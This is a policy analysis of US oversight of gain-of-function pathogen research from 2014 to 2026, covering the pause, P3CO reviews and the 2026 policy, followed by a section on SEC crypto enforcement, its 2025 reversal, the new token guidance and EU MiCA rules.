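Officials first commissioned a study of risks and benefits from Gryphon Scientific, which published it in April 2016. Gryphon compared gain-of-function experiments with other ways of reaching the same scientific and public health goals. By Evans's count, it found the experiments uniquely useful for 9 of 24 goals in influenza research and 3 of 13 in coronavirus research. Other methods would do for the rest, so both sides of the debate could cite the study.

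The advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016. It concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra scrutiny, namely work expected to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It recommended a set of principles that any such project would have to satisfy before receiving money. The White House adopted most of them in January 2017. Under this guidance, a project needed the following:

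- independent experts had to find it scientifically sound;
- the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future human pandemic;
- the expected benefits had to justify the risks;
- no equally effective and less risky method could exist for answering the same question;
- the researchers and their institution had to be able to do the work safely and respond to accidents;
- the researchers had to plan to communicate the results responsibly;
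- the form of funding had to allow continuing oversight;
- the project had to be ethically justifiable.

Evans argues that the requirement about alternative methods excludes almost nothing. A different method nearly always answers a slightly different question, so an applicant can nearly always claim that no alternative exists. For example, one study might identify the exact changes that let a particular strain spread, and a safer one might identify the kinds of change that matter across many strains. The second study could be more useful for monitoring wild viruses, but it does not address "the same question". The board had wanted reviewers to consider methods that gave the same or very similar information, but the principle does not include this broader wording.

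*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the January 2017 guidance did not lift the pause. Each department had to set up its own review before it could resume funding. HHS issued its framework eleven months later, on December 19, and NIH published its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) the same day. No other department created such a review, so under the guidance the others never met the condition for lifting their part of the pause. This made little practical difference because none of them reported funding research of this kind.

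### Four projects in seven years

The HHS review is usually called P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". A proposal first went through NIH's normal scientific peer review. If NIH staff then expected the work to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential, they referred the proposal to a review group at HHS, along with a risk-benefit analysis and a plan for reducing the risks. The group could find the project acceptable, ask for changes or find it unacceptable, and the funding institute made the final decision.

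This was a standing procedure rather than a fixed rule. Biosecurity experts Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz considered the principles reasonable but thought the review process could be stronger, according to a summary of their article by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

ASPR's *Research Reviews* gives the outcome of every case. The first two projects passed peer review in 2013 and received money before the 2014 pause. During the pause, the researchers used the money for other work under the same awards. NIAID referred both projects to HHS in 2018. The group approved them with changes meant to raise their benefits and lower their risks, and NIAID released the funds in 2019. One of the two, on the transmissibility of bird flu in mammals, lost its NIH support again in August 2020, so its risky experiments had federal funding for little more than a year after a hold of more than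 four years.

The third project, referred in 2019, was part of a large network of influenza research centers. The group rejected the part that involved enhanced pathogens, and NIAID funded the rest. The fourth, referred in 2024, received no funding. Reviewers thus turned down half of the projects they saw, in whole or in part. The weakness was at the referral stage, because hardly any projects reached them. NIAID made no referrals between 2019 and 2024, a period that includes the whole COVID-19 emergency.

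The review was also hard to observe from outside. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, a 2020 commentary, criticized HHS for approving new experiments without telling the public or describing how it reached its decision. A news report revealed the approvals in early 2019. HHS still does not publish the two rejected proposals, saying that the government did not fund the work.

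### Why so few reviews

One explanation is that the definition was narrow, covering only pathogens likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause significant illness and death. The virus that causes COVID-19 has a low fatality rate but killed millions because it spread so well. An experiment expected to produce a similar virus might have fallen outside the review. The framework also generally exempted surveillance of circulating viruses and vaccine development.

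Critics of NIH prefer another explanation, which is that the agency that wanted to fund the research also decided whether to send it for review. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, has made this argument for years, including to a Senate subcommittee in 2022. He says the framework had little effect in practice because officials failed to refer most of the projects it covered. An unnamed NIH official gave the journalist Katherine Eban a similar account for *Vanity Fair*. According to the passage quoted in Mind Matters' *U.S. Moratorium(ish) on Gain-of-Function Research* (2021), staff had met the framework with "shrugs and eye rolls", and researchers had carried on with gain-of-function work regardless. One anonymous remark is weak evidence of what a whole agency did. The official also said, "If you ban gain-of-function research, you ban all of virology", which suggests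 that the official was using the term much more broadly than the framework did.

Third, there may have been few risky proposals. Even the pause, with its broader wording, had applied to only 18 projects, and NIH exempted seven of those. Researchers who had watched colleagues lose several years may also have stopped proposing such experiments. In that case, the small number of reviews could be a sign of success, just as banks that stay solvent because they hold extra capital don't appear in the figures on failing banks.

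To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know how many borderline proposals NIH staff considered and why they did not refer them. NIH never published this. Official inquiries did find faults that fit the first two. GAO concluded in January 2023 that HHS had not spelled out what it meant for staff to "reasonably anticipate" a dangerous result, so different officials could apply the test differently. (AI developers later faced a similar difficulty in deciding when a model had reached their thresholds for biological risk.)

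The advisory board reported in March 2023 that the definition was too narrow and could miss dangerous research. It recommended reviewing work on pathogens of moderate as well as high transmissibility or virulence if they were likely to pose a severe threat to public health. It also recommended ending the automatic exemptions for surveillance and vaccines. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) had described an earlier draft that also aimed to cover pathogens with lower fatality rates. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for tighter rules since the ferret experiments, said the draft made important advances but left a lot unaddressed.

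Many virologists thought the board's proposals went too far. In *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, a group of them objected in 2023 that more reviews would delay the work a country depends on in an outbreak. They asked whether scientists could have tracked new variants and developed vaccines so quickly in the first year of COVID-19 under such a system. Even an expedited review takes time, and information about a spreading virus loses much of its value within weeks. At the least, they wanted a precise list of the surveillance and vaccine activities that would need approval.

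The narrow definition is the best-supported explanation, because anyone can read it and see what it leaves out. The criticism of referrals is plausible and serious, but the evidence for it comes mostly from disputed individual cases. The dispute over the Wuhan experiments is also partly about the definition, since people can agree on what happened in the laboratory and still disagree about whether it counts as enhancing a pathogen.

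### A new policy, and an order to replace it

In May 2024, the White House released a policy that combined P3CO with the older rules on research that others could misuse. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* article republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, reported that the policy required special review for more studies than before but was narrower than an earlier proposal. Research on extinct pathogens would receive the closest scrutiny. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He called it clearer and more specific than the old guidance but regretted that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky projects.

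The government gave institutions a year to prepare for the 2024 policy. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and universities had made their arrangements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

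The order was an improvised halt like the one in 2014, although it followed no particular experiment or accident. Its scope was wider because it defined the research by its possible outcomes instead of naming particular viruses. Some researchers welcomed it, and Lipsitch supported it cautiously. Others told *Science* that the wording was vague and could stop low-risk studies that promised large benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where Lipsitch then worked.

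The 2025 suspensions gave the critics some support. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects were suspended that year, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is dangerous, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. The suspension also stopped some antibody studies that did not directly involve modifying a pathogen. In 2014, by contrast, every project on the list concerned a respiratory virus that could plausibly cause a pandemic.

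The replacement policy missed its 120-day deadline. The magazine Reason (2025) reported that it was still not out in mid-September 2025, and the White House did not approve it until July 20, 2026, 441 days after the order.

### The rules in late 2026

The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright. The ban covers a study only if it aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes and could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, changing which species it can infect, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The policy also bans funding for research in "countries of concern" and for foreign institutions and individuals that the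 government designates.

A second category, "potential" dangerous research, may receive money after review. It covers work that experts would expect to have a more than trivial chance of such an outcome. The process has several steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether a proposal might meet either definition and confirms the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution prepare a first analysis of risks and benefits.
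3. If the funding agency is interested, they prepare a full analysis and a plan that keeps the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.
4. A single national review body, separate from the individual funders, makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days.
5. The agency decides, and the institution checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

If a funded project unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The researcher and the institution can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years if they fail to recognize and report such research.

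These provisions respond to the main complaint about P3CO. Researchers now have to answer the question for every proposal, and the national body may audit up to 25 percent of the "no" answers each year. If it publishes the results, outsiders could finally estimate how many risky proposals escape review. The penalties will probably also lead researchers to answer "yes" when in doubt, since a mistaken "no" might lose them five years of funding and an unnecessary review would delay them by only a few months. Reviewers could then receive far more than four projects, most of them harmless.

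The policy has moved from lists of pathogens to a description of harmful results. It can therefore cover pathogens that nobody has thought to list, but its outcome is harder to predict. In Kaplow's terms, officials have replaced a rule with something closer to a standard. Lipsitch said that its implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", in a *Science* report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, saw the policy as an attempt to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) told CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. In its full statement, cited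 in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM warned that the broad categories would weaken the response to future outbreaks.

The 2025 suspension is still in effect. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires agencies to issue their guidance and the national review body to exist before it can be lifted. The policy called for the body within 90 days (by October 18) and guidance to institutions within 120 days (by November 17), although another passage allows agencies 180 days (until mid-January 2027). Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed no NIH guidance on November 24. As of early December, ASPR had announced only that a federally funded research center would run the review body, with details to follow.

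Each halt in this field has outlasted the period its organizers first announced or expected:

| Halt | Expected length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' voluntary halt, January 2012 | 60 days | Ended after about a year |
| Federal funding pause, October 2014 | Until some time in 2015 | Ended after 38 months |
| Federal suspension, May 2025 | New policy due in 120 days | Policy took 441 days; suspension still in force after 19 months |

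In all three cases, ending the pause depended on someone finishing a policy, and missing the deadline had no automatic effect. By contrast, under the law on failing banks, a regulator who does nothing by the deadline can no longer wait. A similar clause here might have let each paused project resume after a set period unless officials renewed the halt with written reasons. But a dangerous experiment could then have restarted merely because an office was slow.

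### The pause on the three tests

The 2014 pause was mostly proportionate in scope, but it lasted too long. It covered work on three kinds of virus that could plausibly cause a pandemic, affected 18 projects, and let officials exempt work with urgent benefits. A temporary stop was a reasonable precaution because the research might have caused a pandemic and federal laboratories had just had serious accidents. But the study and recommendations meant to justify the delay were complete by May 2016, and officials spent the remaining nineteen months drafting and adopting rules. The pause was also too narrow in one respect, because it did not cover privately funded work.

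The pause has a mixed record on credibility. Researchers could not have foreseen it from the government's earlier conduct, and the policy issued a month before did not signal it. Once officials had announced the pause, they carried it out, sending letters to particular laboratories. At least two projects that had already won funding had to spend it on something else. Doubtful cases went to staff at the funding agency, which is why people still argue about whether the pause covered everything it should have.

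The pause was reversible in law but only partly reversible in practice. Officials ended it in 2017 through a published procedure, and researchers who could redirect their grants kept their money. But the two projects that later went through P3CO did not receive their funds until 2019, so those researchers could not resume their experiments until well after the pause had ended.

### The standing review on the three tests

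P3CO handled the projects it reviewed more proportionately than the pause had. Reviewers could attach conditions, or reject one part of a large program and let the rest continue. But the framework was too narrow. It put too little emphasis on pathogens that spread easily but kill a small share of those infected, and it covered only projects that HHS funded.

The review system had poor credibility. A trigger that depends on what officials "reasonably anticipate" can work if outsiders can check how officials apply it, but NIH published no record of the proposals it chose not to refer. The two rejections show that the review group was willing to refuse funding. They could not reassure critics who believed that most risky work never reached the group, and NIH had no figures to prove those critics wrong.

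Decisions on individual projects were easy to adjust, since a researcher could submit a safer design or continue with the part that raised no concern. The framework itself was perhaps too easy to change. It rested on executive policy, so Congress did not have to vote when one administration rewrote it in 2024 and the next ordered a replacement a year later. Universities spent that year preparing for the 2024 rules and now have to build new committees and training for the 2026 rules, which a later president could also withdraw without Congress.

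## US crypto enforcement and its reversal, 2017 to 2026

Many US crypto firms learned what the law required of them only when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stocks and other investments, sued them or a competitor, whereas the laboratories affected by the 2014 pause received letters naming the projects that had to stop. From 2017 to early 2025, the SEC applied a legal test from 1946 to crypto through individual lawsuits and settlements, and wrote almost no rules specific to the technology. Critics called this regulation by enforcement. Under a new administration, the SEC dropped seven crypto cases in the first half of 2025, including its two largest, and in 2026 it proposed its first detailed crypto rules.

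### A new kind of asset and an old test

A blockchain is a shared record of who owns what, maintained by a network of computers without a central operator. Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, lets people run their own programs on it. A few dozen lines of code can create a token, a digital unit that people can own, transfer and sell. Selling shares to the public had always taken lawyers, accountants and usually a bank, but now one programmer could create a token in an afternoon, sell it to strangers around the world and see it trade on an online exchange within weeks. Such sales, which their organizers called initial coin offerings, raised billions of dollars in 2017.

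Under US law, anyone who offers a security to the public must register the offering with the SEC and disclose information about the business, unless an exemption applies. Exchanges and brokers that handle securities must register too. The legal definition of a security includes stocks and bonds, but also the "investment contract", which Congress never defined.

The Supreme Court supplied a definition in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946). The Howey company sold small plots of orange grove in Florida, mostly to people who lived elsewhere and knew nothing about growing fruit. It also offered to tend the trees, sell the oranges and pay each owner a share of the profits. The Court treated the whole package as a security, because the buyers were really investing in Howey's business. Under the resulting Howey test, a transaction is an investment contract if it involves:

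1. an investment of money
2. in a common enterprise
3. with a reasonable expectation of profits
4. that come from the efforts of others.

The SEC first applied this test to tokens in July 2017, in a report on an organization called The DAO. In spring 2016, The DAO had sold about 1.15 billion tokens for ether, Ethereum's own currency, then worth roughly $150 million. Token holders were supposed to vote on which projects to fund and to share any earnings.

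The first three parts of the test were fairly easy to apply. Buyers paid in ether, and an investment of "money" can be anything of value. The DAO pooled their ether to pay for projects, which made it a common enterprise. Its promoters had told buyers that the projects could earn them a return.

The fourth part was harder because the holders had votes. But the German company Slock.it had designed The DAO, and curators it chose decided which proposals could go to a vote. The holders were numerous, scattered and mostly anonymous, so they could hardly organize to exercise control. The SEC concluded that the holders depended on the efforts of Slock.it and the curators, and that the tokens were securities.

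By then a hacker had diverted about a third of The DAO's ether, and Ethereum's users had rewritten the blockchain's record to recover it. The SEC decided not to sue anyone and published its report as a warning to others.

### One lawsuit at a time

In announcing the report, the SEC (2017) said that whether a sale involved a security would "depend on the facts and circumstances". One sale of a token could therefore involve a security while another sale of the same token did not. For example, someone who buys a token to pay for file storage on a working network is buying a service, while someone who buys it before the network exists, because the developers promise its price will rise, is probably making an investment.

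The SEC did well in its early cases. In October 2019, it obtained an emergency order to stop the messaging company Telegram from distributing tokens that investors had bought for $1.7 billion. A judge sided with the SEC the following March, and Telegram agreed to return more than $1.2 billion to investors and pay an $18.5 million penalty. In November 2022, a judge in New Hampshire ruled that LBRY, a small video-sharing company, had offered its tokens as securities even though some people bought them to use on its network.

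The SEC's case against Ripple, a payments company, had a mixed result. Ripple had been selling a token called XRP since 2013. The SEC sued in December 2020 and alleged that the company had raised more than $1.3 billion in unregistered sales. In July 2023, Judge Analisa Torres in New York divided the sales according to who had bought the tokens. She ruled that about $729 million in direct sales to institutions were investment contracts, because the buyers knew that their money went to Ripple and had heard how it planned to increase XRP's value. She ruled that about $758 million in anonymous sales on exchanges were not, because those buyers could not know whether their money went to Ripple or to another seller.

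The distinction follows from the fourth part of the test, but it meant that the securities laws protected institutions and not the public, although Congress wrote those laws largely to protect ordinary investors. Eighteen days later, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same court rejected Torres's distinction in a fraud case against Terraform Labs, another token issuer, which left exchanges with conflicting rulings on whether they could list a token. The SEC had asked for almost $2 billion from Ripple, but in August 2024 Torres ordered the company to pay $125 million.

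In June 2023, the SEC sued Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, and Binance, the largest in the world, on consecutive days. The Coinbase complaint alleged that at least 13 of the tokens traded there were securities and that Coinbase had therefore operated as an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency. The Binance complaint made similar claims but also accused the company and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, of mixing customers' assets with those of other companies Zhao controlled, misleading investors about safeguards against fake trades on the US platform, and secretly letting valuable US customers use an exchange that was supposed to be closed to them.

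In 2024, judges allowed most of both cases to continue. In the Coinbase case, Judge Katherine Polk Failla found that the transactions fitted comfortably within a framework courts had used for nearly eighty years. But in January 2025 she let Coinbase appeal before trial, because judges had disagreed about how the Howey test applies when investors resell tokens to each other.

### A petition for written rules

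Coinbase asked the SEC for written rules in July 2022. It argued that the special features of digital assets made compliance with existing rules "economically and even technically infeasible", in the words of *Administrative Procedure Act-Digital Assets-Rule Makiing*, a summary of the case by the law firm Rieders Travis. The SEC did not answer, so in April 2023 Coinbase asked a court to order it to respond. The SEC sued Coinbase six weeks later.

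The SEC finally refused the petition in December 2023, in a single paragraph. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Third Circuit Demands Greater Clarity From SEC Regarding Digital Asset Regulation* (2025) lists the SEC's three reasons: it disagreed that existing law was unworkable, it was busy writing other rules, and it preferred to proceed in small steps.

Coinbase challenged the SEC's refusal in the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which ruled on January 13, 2025. All three judges found the SEC's explanation "conclusory and insufficiently reasoned" and sent the petition back for the agency to give a better explanation. Judges usually give agencies wide latitude to decide which rules to write, and Kramer Levin's *Third Circuit Chides SEC for Terse Refusal to Engage in Crypto Rulemaking* notes that the SEC lost under the most deferential version of an already lenient test.

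The ruling was still a limited victory for Coinbase. Jones Day's *Unanimous Third Circuit SEC Must Justify Crypto Rulemaking Refusal* (2025) notes that the court did not require the SEC to write rules or to prefer rules over lawsuits. The majority also saw no fair-notice problem in the SEC's general position that digital assets may be securities. But it accepted that a firm might raise that objection when the SEC sued over a particular token, according to Ropes & Gray's *Third Circuit Coinbase Decision Pressures SEC on Crypto Rulemaking* (2025).

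Judge Stephanos Bibas went further in a separate opinion. He wrote that the SEC kept suing crypto companies for breaking the law, "yet it will not tell them how to comply", which he considered a serious constitutional problem.

### The argument for enforcement

The Howey test is a standard in Kaplow's sense, which makes it difficult to evade. If Congress had defined a token as a security only when it paid holders a share of profits, issuers would have dropped the payments and promised to raise the token's price instead. Buyers would have faced the same risks without any protection. The Supreme Court chose a definition that could adapt to the "countless and variable schemes" of promoters.

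A detailed rule might also have become outdated quickly. In 2017, the obvious subject for such a rule was the initial coin offering, which had nearly disappeared by 2019. Later problems came from exchanges, lending programs and stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar.

Fraud was also common, and the SEC could hardly have made victims wait until it finished writing rules. The advisory firm Satis Group estimated in 2018 that about four in five initial coin offerings were scams, although these had attracted only about a tenth of the money. TerraUSD, a stablecoin from Terraform Labs, collapsed in May 2022 along with a related token, wiping out about $40 billion. FTX, then one of the largest exchanges, failed that November with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing.

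This argument supports some of the SEC's cases much better than others. A jury found Terraform and its founder liable for fraud in April 2024. But the law against fraud applied whether or not Coinbase registered, and suing Coinbase would not have protected the customers of FTX, which ran its main exchange from the Bahamas. According to Kramer Levin, Bibas observed that the SEC's crackdown followed the 2022 crash and the fall of FTX. Officials had likewise paused gain-of-function research in 2014 after unrelated laboratory accidents.

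Defenders of the SEC say that firms had notice. The law firm Davis Polk (2017) told its clients that the DAO report was a "clear announcement" that new offerings would face close scrutiny. Before Coinbase went public in 2021, it warned investors that regulators might decide that some tokens on its exchange were securities, so it cannot easily claim to be surprised by that risk.

### The argument against it

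Firms knew that the law might apply, but officials gave them conflicting answers about when. In June 2018, a senior SEC official, William Hinman, said in a speech that current sales of ether were not securities transactions. The speech was not binding, and in March 2023 New York's attorney general sued an exchange, arguing that ether was a security. That same month, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, sued Binance, arguing that ether was a commodity. In April, the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, repeatedly declined to tell a House committee whether ether was a security.

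Gensler also seemed to change position on the exchanges. In May 2021, he told Congress that crypto exchanges had no regulatory framework at either the SEC or the CFTC and suggested that only Congress could provide one. By 2023, he said that the existing law was clear and that exchanges should register.

Regulators often penalized crypto firms before making clear how the law applied to them. In February 2023, the exchange Kraken paid $30 million and closed its US staking service to settle SEC charges. Staking means locking up tokens to help a blockchain confirm transactions, in return for a reward. Hester Peirce, a Republican SEC commissioner, objected that a lawsuit was neither a fair nor an efficient way to tell a new industry what the law was. She also doubted that the SEC could have registered such a service if Kraken had applied.

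Her doubt applied to exchanges too. A registered US stock exchange can admit only brokers as members, but Coinbase served millions of customers directly. Registered exchanges can also list only securities, so they could not have offered bitcoin, which everyone agreed was not a security. Token issuers had to fill out forms designed for companies with directors, accounts and shareholders, which was awkward if no company ran the token's network.

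Firms could sometimes get SEC approval to sell tokens to the public. Blockstack, a software company, did so in 2019 under an exemption for smaller issuers, but few others followed. The process reportedly took ten months and cost about $2 million in fees, for an offering that raised about $15 million.

The two sides partly address different questions. The defenders are right that firms had notice the law might apply to them, and the critics are right that firms did not know how to comply with it. The Third Circuit's majority and Bibas left the matter in roughly the same place.

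### The dismissals of 2025

Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and Gensler resigned that day. On January 21, the SEC's acting chair, Mark Uyeda, set up a task force under Peirce to clarify how the law applied to crypto. The agency dropped its case against Coinbase 37 days later, on February 27.

By the end of May it had dropped six more. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), which reprints an SEC statement, gives the dates:

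| Date in 2025 | Defendant | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Coinbase | Largest US exchange |
| March 27 | Cumberland DRW | Trading firm |
| March 27 | Consensys | Ethereum software company |
| March 27 | Payward (Kraken) | Exchange |
| April 30 | Dragonchain | Token issuer |
| May 2 | Ian Balina | Token promoter |
| May 29 | Binance | World's largest exchange |

The SEC's enforcement actions of all kinds also fell 22 percent, from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 456 in fiscal 2025, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026). These totals are a poor measure of the retreat from crypto, because crypto cases had never been a large share of them. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, counted 46 SEC actions involving crypto in 2023 and 33 in 2024. The fiscal 2025 total also includes an unusually large number of cases that the outgoing leadership filed between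 October 2024 and the inauguration, so the new leadership filed cases at a slower pace than the total suggests.

In April 2026, the SEC repudiated the older cases. Its statement said that a group of cases, including seven crypto registration cases, reflected "a misinterpretation of the federal securities laws", identified no direct harm to investors and brought them no benefit. The Block's *SEC admits 'flaws' in past crypto enforcement, cites misreading of securities law* (2026) treats these seven as the dismissed cases.

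The present SEC believes the cases misread the law, but most judges who had considered the question disagreed. Failla let the Coinbase case go ahead, and a Texas judge ruled that the tokens in Balina's case were securities before the SEC abandoned it. When the SEC dismissed the Coinbase case in 2025, it said its decision did not rest on any assessment of the merits.

The agency continued to bring crypto fraud cases. During fiscal 2025, it charged the company Unicoin with misleading investors and the founder of PGI Global with running a $198 million crypto and currency scheme.

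### Critics of the retreat

In May 2025, Caroline Crenshaw, then the SEC's only Democratic commissioner, accused her colleagues of dismantling the crypto enforcement program. She was objecting to a proposed settlement that would cut Ripple's penalty to $50 million after a judge had already ruled. In her view, the settlement harmed investors and undermined the court's role in interpreting the law. Crenshaw left in January 2026, so only Republicans remained when the SEC issued its new interpretation that March.

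The Binance dismissal is the hardest to defend as a correction of legal error. If the SEC had been wrong about which tokens are securities, it could have dropped those claims and kept the ones about customers' assets and misleading statements. The SEC might have lost some of these too, because they also depended on securities law, but the dismissal means no court will decide whether the accusations were true.

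Critics also point to Trump's financial ties to the crypto industry. Long (2026) wrote for Reuters that Trump "courted crypto cash on the campaign trail" and that his family has profited from its own token. Coinbase and Kraken each gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. In February 2025, the SEC asked a court to pause its fraud case against Justin Sun, a crypto entrepreneur who had bought tens of millions of dollars of tokens from a Trump family venture. Nobody has shown that any of this influenced the SEC, but when a regulator drops a case without explaining what was wrong with it, the public has little reason to rule that out.

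### Five categories of token

On March 17, 2026, the SEC issued the general guidance that Coinbase had requested almost four years earlier. SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) sorts tokens into five categories:

| Category | What it covers | Examples | Itself a security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital commodities | Tokens whose value comes from the operation of a working network and from supply and demand | Bitcoin, ether, Solana, XRP | No |
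| Digital collectibles | Tokens that people buy to collect or use, including meme coins | CryptoPunks | No |
| Digital tools | Tokens with a practical function | Tickets, memberships | No |
| Stablecoins | Tokens meant to hold a steady value | Dollar tokens from licensed issuers | Depends on its features |
| Digital securities | Existing kinds of security in token form | Shares recorded on a blockchain | Yes |

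The release names 18 digital commodities. The agencies chose 16 as examples because each already had a futures contract on a market that the CFTC oversees. They added the other two, Algorand and LBRY Credits, in a footnote. Several of the 18 had featured in the SEC's lawsuits. In its complaint against Coinbase, for example, the SEC had treated Solana and Cardano as securities.

The change is a little less stark than it looks, because a token that is not a security can still be sold under an investment contract. Suppose a start-up sells a token and promises to build a network where people will use it. The buyers are relying on the start-up's work, so the sale is an investment contract. Once the start-up has kept its promises and the network runs without it, people can trade the token as a commodity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC Issues Interpretation Applying Federal Securities Laws to Crypto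 Assets* (2026) notes that the contract can also end because the issuer fails to keep its promises. Some buyers would then lose the protection of securities law for later trades just when the project had gone wrong, though they could presumably still sue over the original sale.

Firms can now look up many of the main tokens in a list, but the interpretation is less durable than a formal rule. The SEC's task force gathered more than 300 written submissions beforehand, but the agency issued the interpretation without first publishing a proposal for formal comment, and a later commission could withdraw it the same way. The interpretation leaves the Howey test in place as binding precedent. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Davis Wright Tremaine expects court challenges unless Congress directly supports the interpretation.

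On August 18, 2026, the SEC began the slower process of writing formal rules by proposing Regulation Crypto Assets. Under the proposal, a start-up could raise up to $5 million over four years without full registration, and a larger issuer could raise up to $75 million a year (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets, White House Hosts Crypto Meeting*, 2026). An issuer could also end a token's investment contract by certifying to the SEC that it had finished its promised work or permanently stopped it (Croke Fairchild, *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”*, 2026). Public comments were due by October 20, and the proposal has no legal effect until the SEC adopts a final version.

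### What Congress has settled

Congress has passed one major crypto law, the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025. It covers stablecoins meant for payments. An issuer needs a license and must hold a dollar of cash or safe short-term assets for every dollar of tokens. A token that meets the law's conditions is not a security.

The bill first failed a procedural vote, 48 to 49, amid Democratic concerns about the Trump family's crypto business, as American Banker's *Stablecoin bill fails procedural vote as Democrats back out* reported. It later passed with substantial support from both parties, so it is more likely to survive a change of government than anything the SEC has done alone.

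The law still depends on regulators to fill in the details, and they have missed the July 2026 deadline Congress set for issuing their rules. Daniel and colleagues report that the Treasury published another proposal that August, and that the main regulator of national banks promised its final licensing rule by November. The law takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

A broader bill, the CLARITY Act, would write into law how the SEC and the CFTC divide responsibilities. The House passed its version in 2025. On September 15, 2026, a Senate motion to take up the bill failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to Stablecoin Insider's *Thune Files Cloture on CLARITY Act, Setting Up September 15 Vote* (2026). Senators had not agreed whether crypto firms could pay rewards to people who hold stablecoins, which banks see as competition for deposits.

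The bill expires on January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends and Democrats take over both chambers. *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) considers passage before then unlikely and a Democratic rewrite more likely. The CFTC's chairman has said he will have his staff propose rules under existing law if the bill fails. Whether most tokens are securities therefore still depends mainly on an interpretation that the next administration could withdraw.

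### The European approach

The European Union wrote its crypto rules before it did most of its enforcement. The European Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) in September 2020, three months before the SEC sued Ripple. Lawmakers adopted it in the spring of 2023. The parts on stablecoins took effect in June 2024 and the rest in December 2024, and member states could give existing firms until July 2026 to get a license.

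MiCA's requirements do not depend on whether buyers of a token expect to profit from someone else's work. The issuer of an ordinary token must publish a white paper with prescribed contents and send it to a national regulator in advance, but does not need its approval. Retail buyers usually have 14 days to change their minds. Offers that raise less than €1 million in a year are exempt from the white paper requirement. An exchange licensed in one member state can operate in all of them.

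The deadlines in MiCA, the EU's crypto regulation, seem to have been credible, since Coinbase and Binance acted without regulators first having to win a lawsuit against either exchange. Tether, which issues the world's largest stablecoin, did not obtain authorization under MiCA. Coinbase removed Tether's token for European customers in December 2024, and Binance stopped them from trading it on its main market in March 2025.

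MiCA also has weaknesses. It excludes tokens that already count as financial instruments under older EU law, and national regulators have to decide which ones do, so the EU still faces a version of the American question of whether a token is a security. It largely leaves out services that run without any company in charge. National regulators may also compete to attract firms by approving them quickly. In July 2025, the EU's securities authority found that Malta's regulator should have examined one applicant more thoroughly before licensing it.

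The EU was also reacting to events. It wrote MiCA three years after the boom in coin offerings, and Facebook's 2019 plan for a global currency prompted much of the part on stablecoins. But firms and officials had the rules more than a year before they took effect, and the dates did not depend on who would be in office.

### Improvisation or a change of government?

The 2024 election could explain the whole American reversal. A new president can redirect an agency whether it has relied on lawsuits or on rules, and the speed of the change in early 2025 was plainly due to politics.

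Still, several of the problems predate the election. In 2023, two judges of the same court disagreed about whether the way a buyer acquires a token affects its legal status. The SEC took seventeen months to answer Coinbase's petition, and its answer was a paragraph long. Bill Clinton, Trump and Joe Biden had each appointed one of the three appeals judges who rejected that answer. The improvised approach also predates the Biden administration, since the SEC published the DAO report and sued Telegram and Ripple under a chair whom Trump had appointed.

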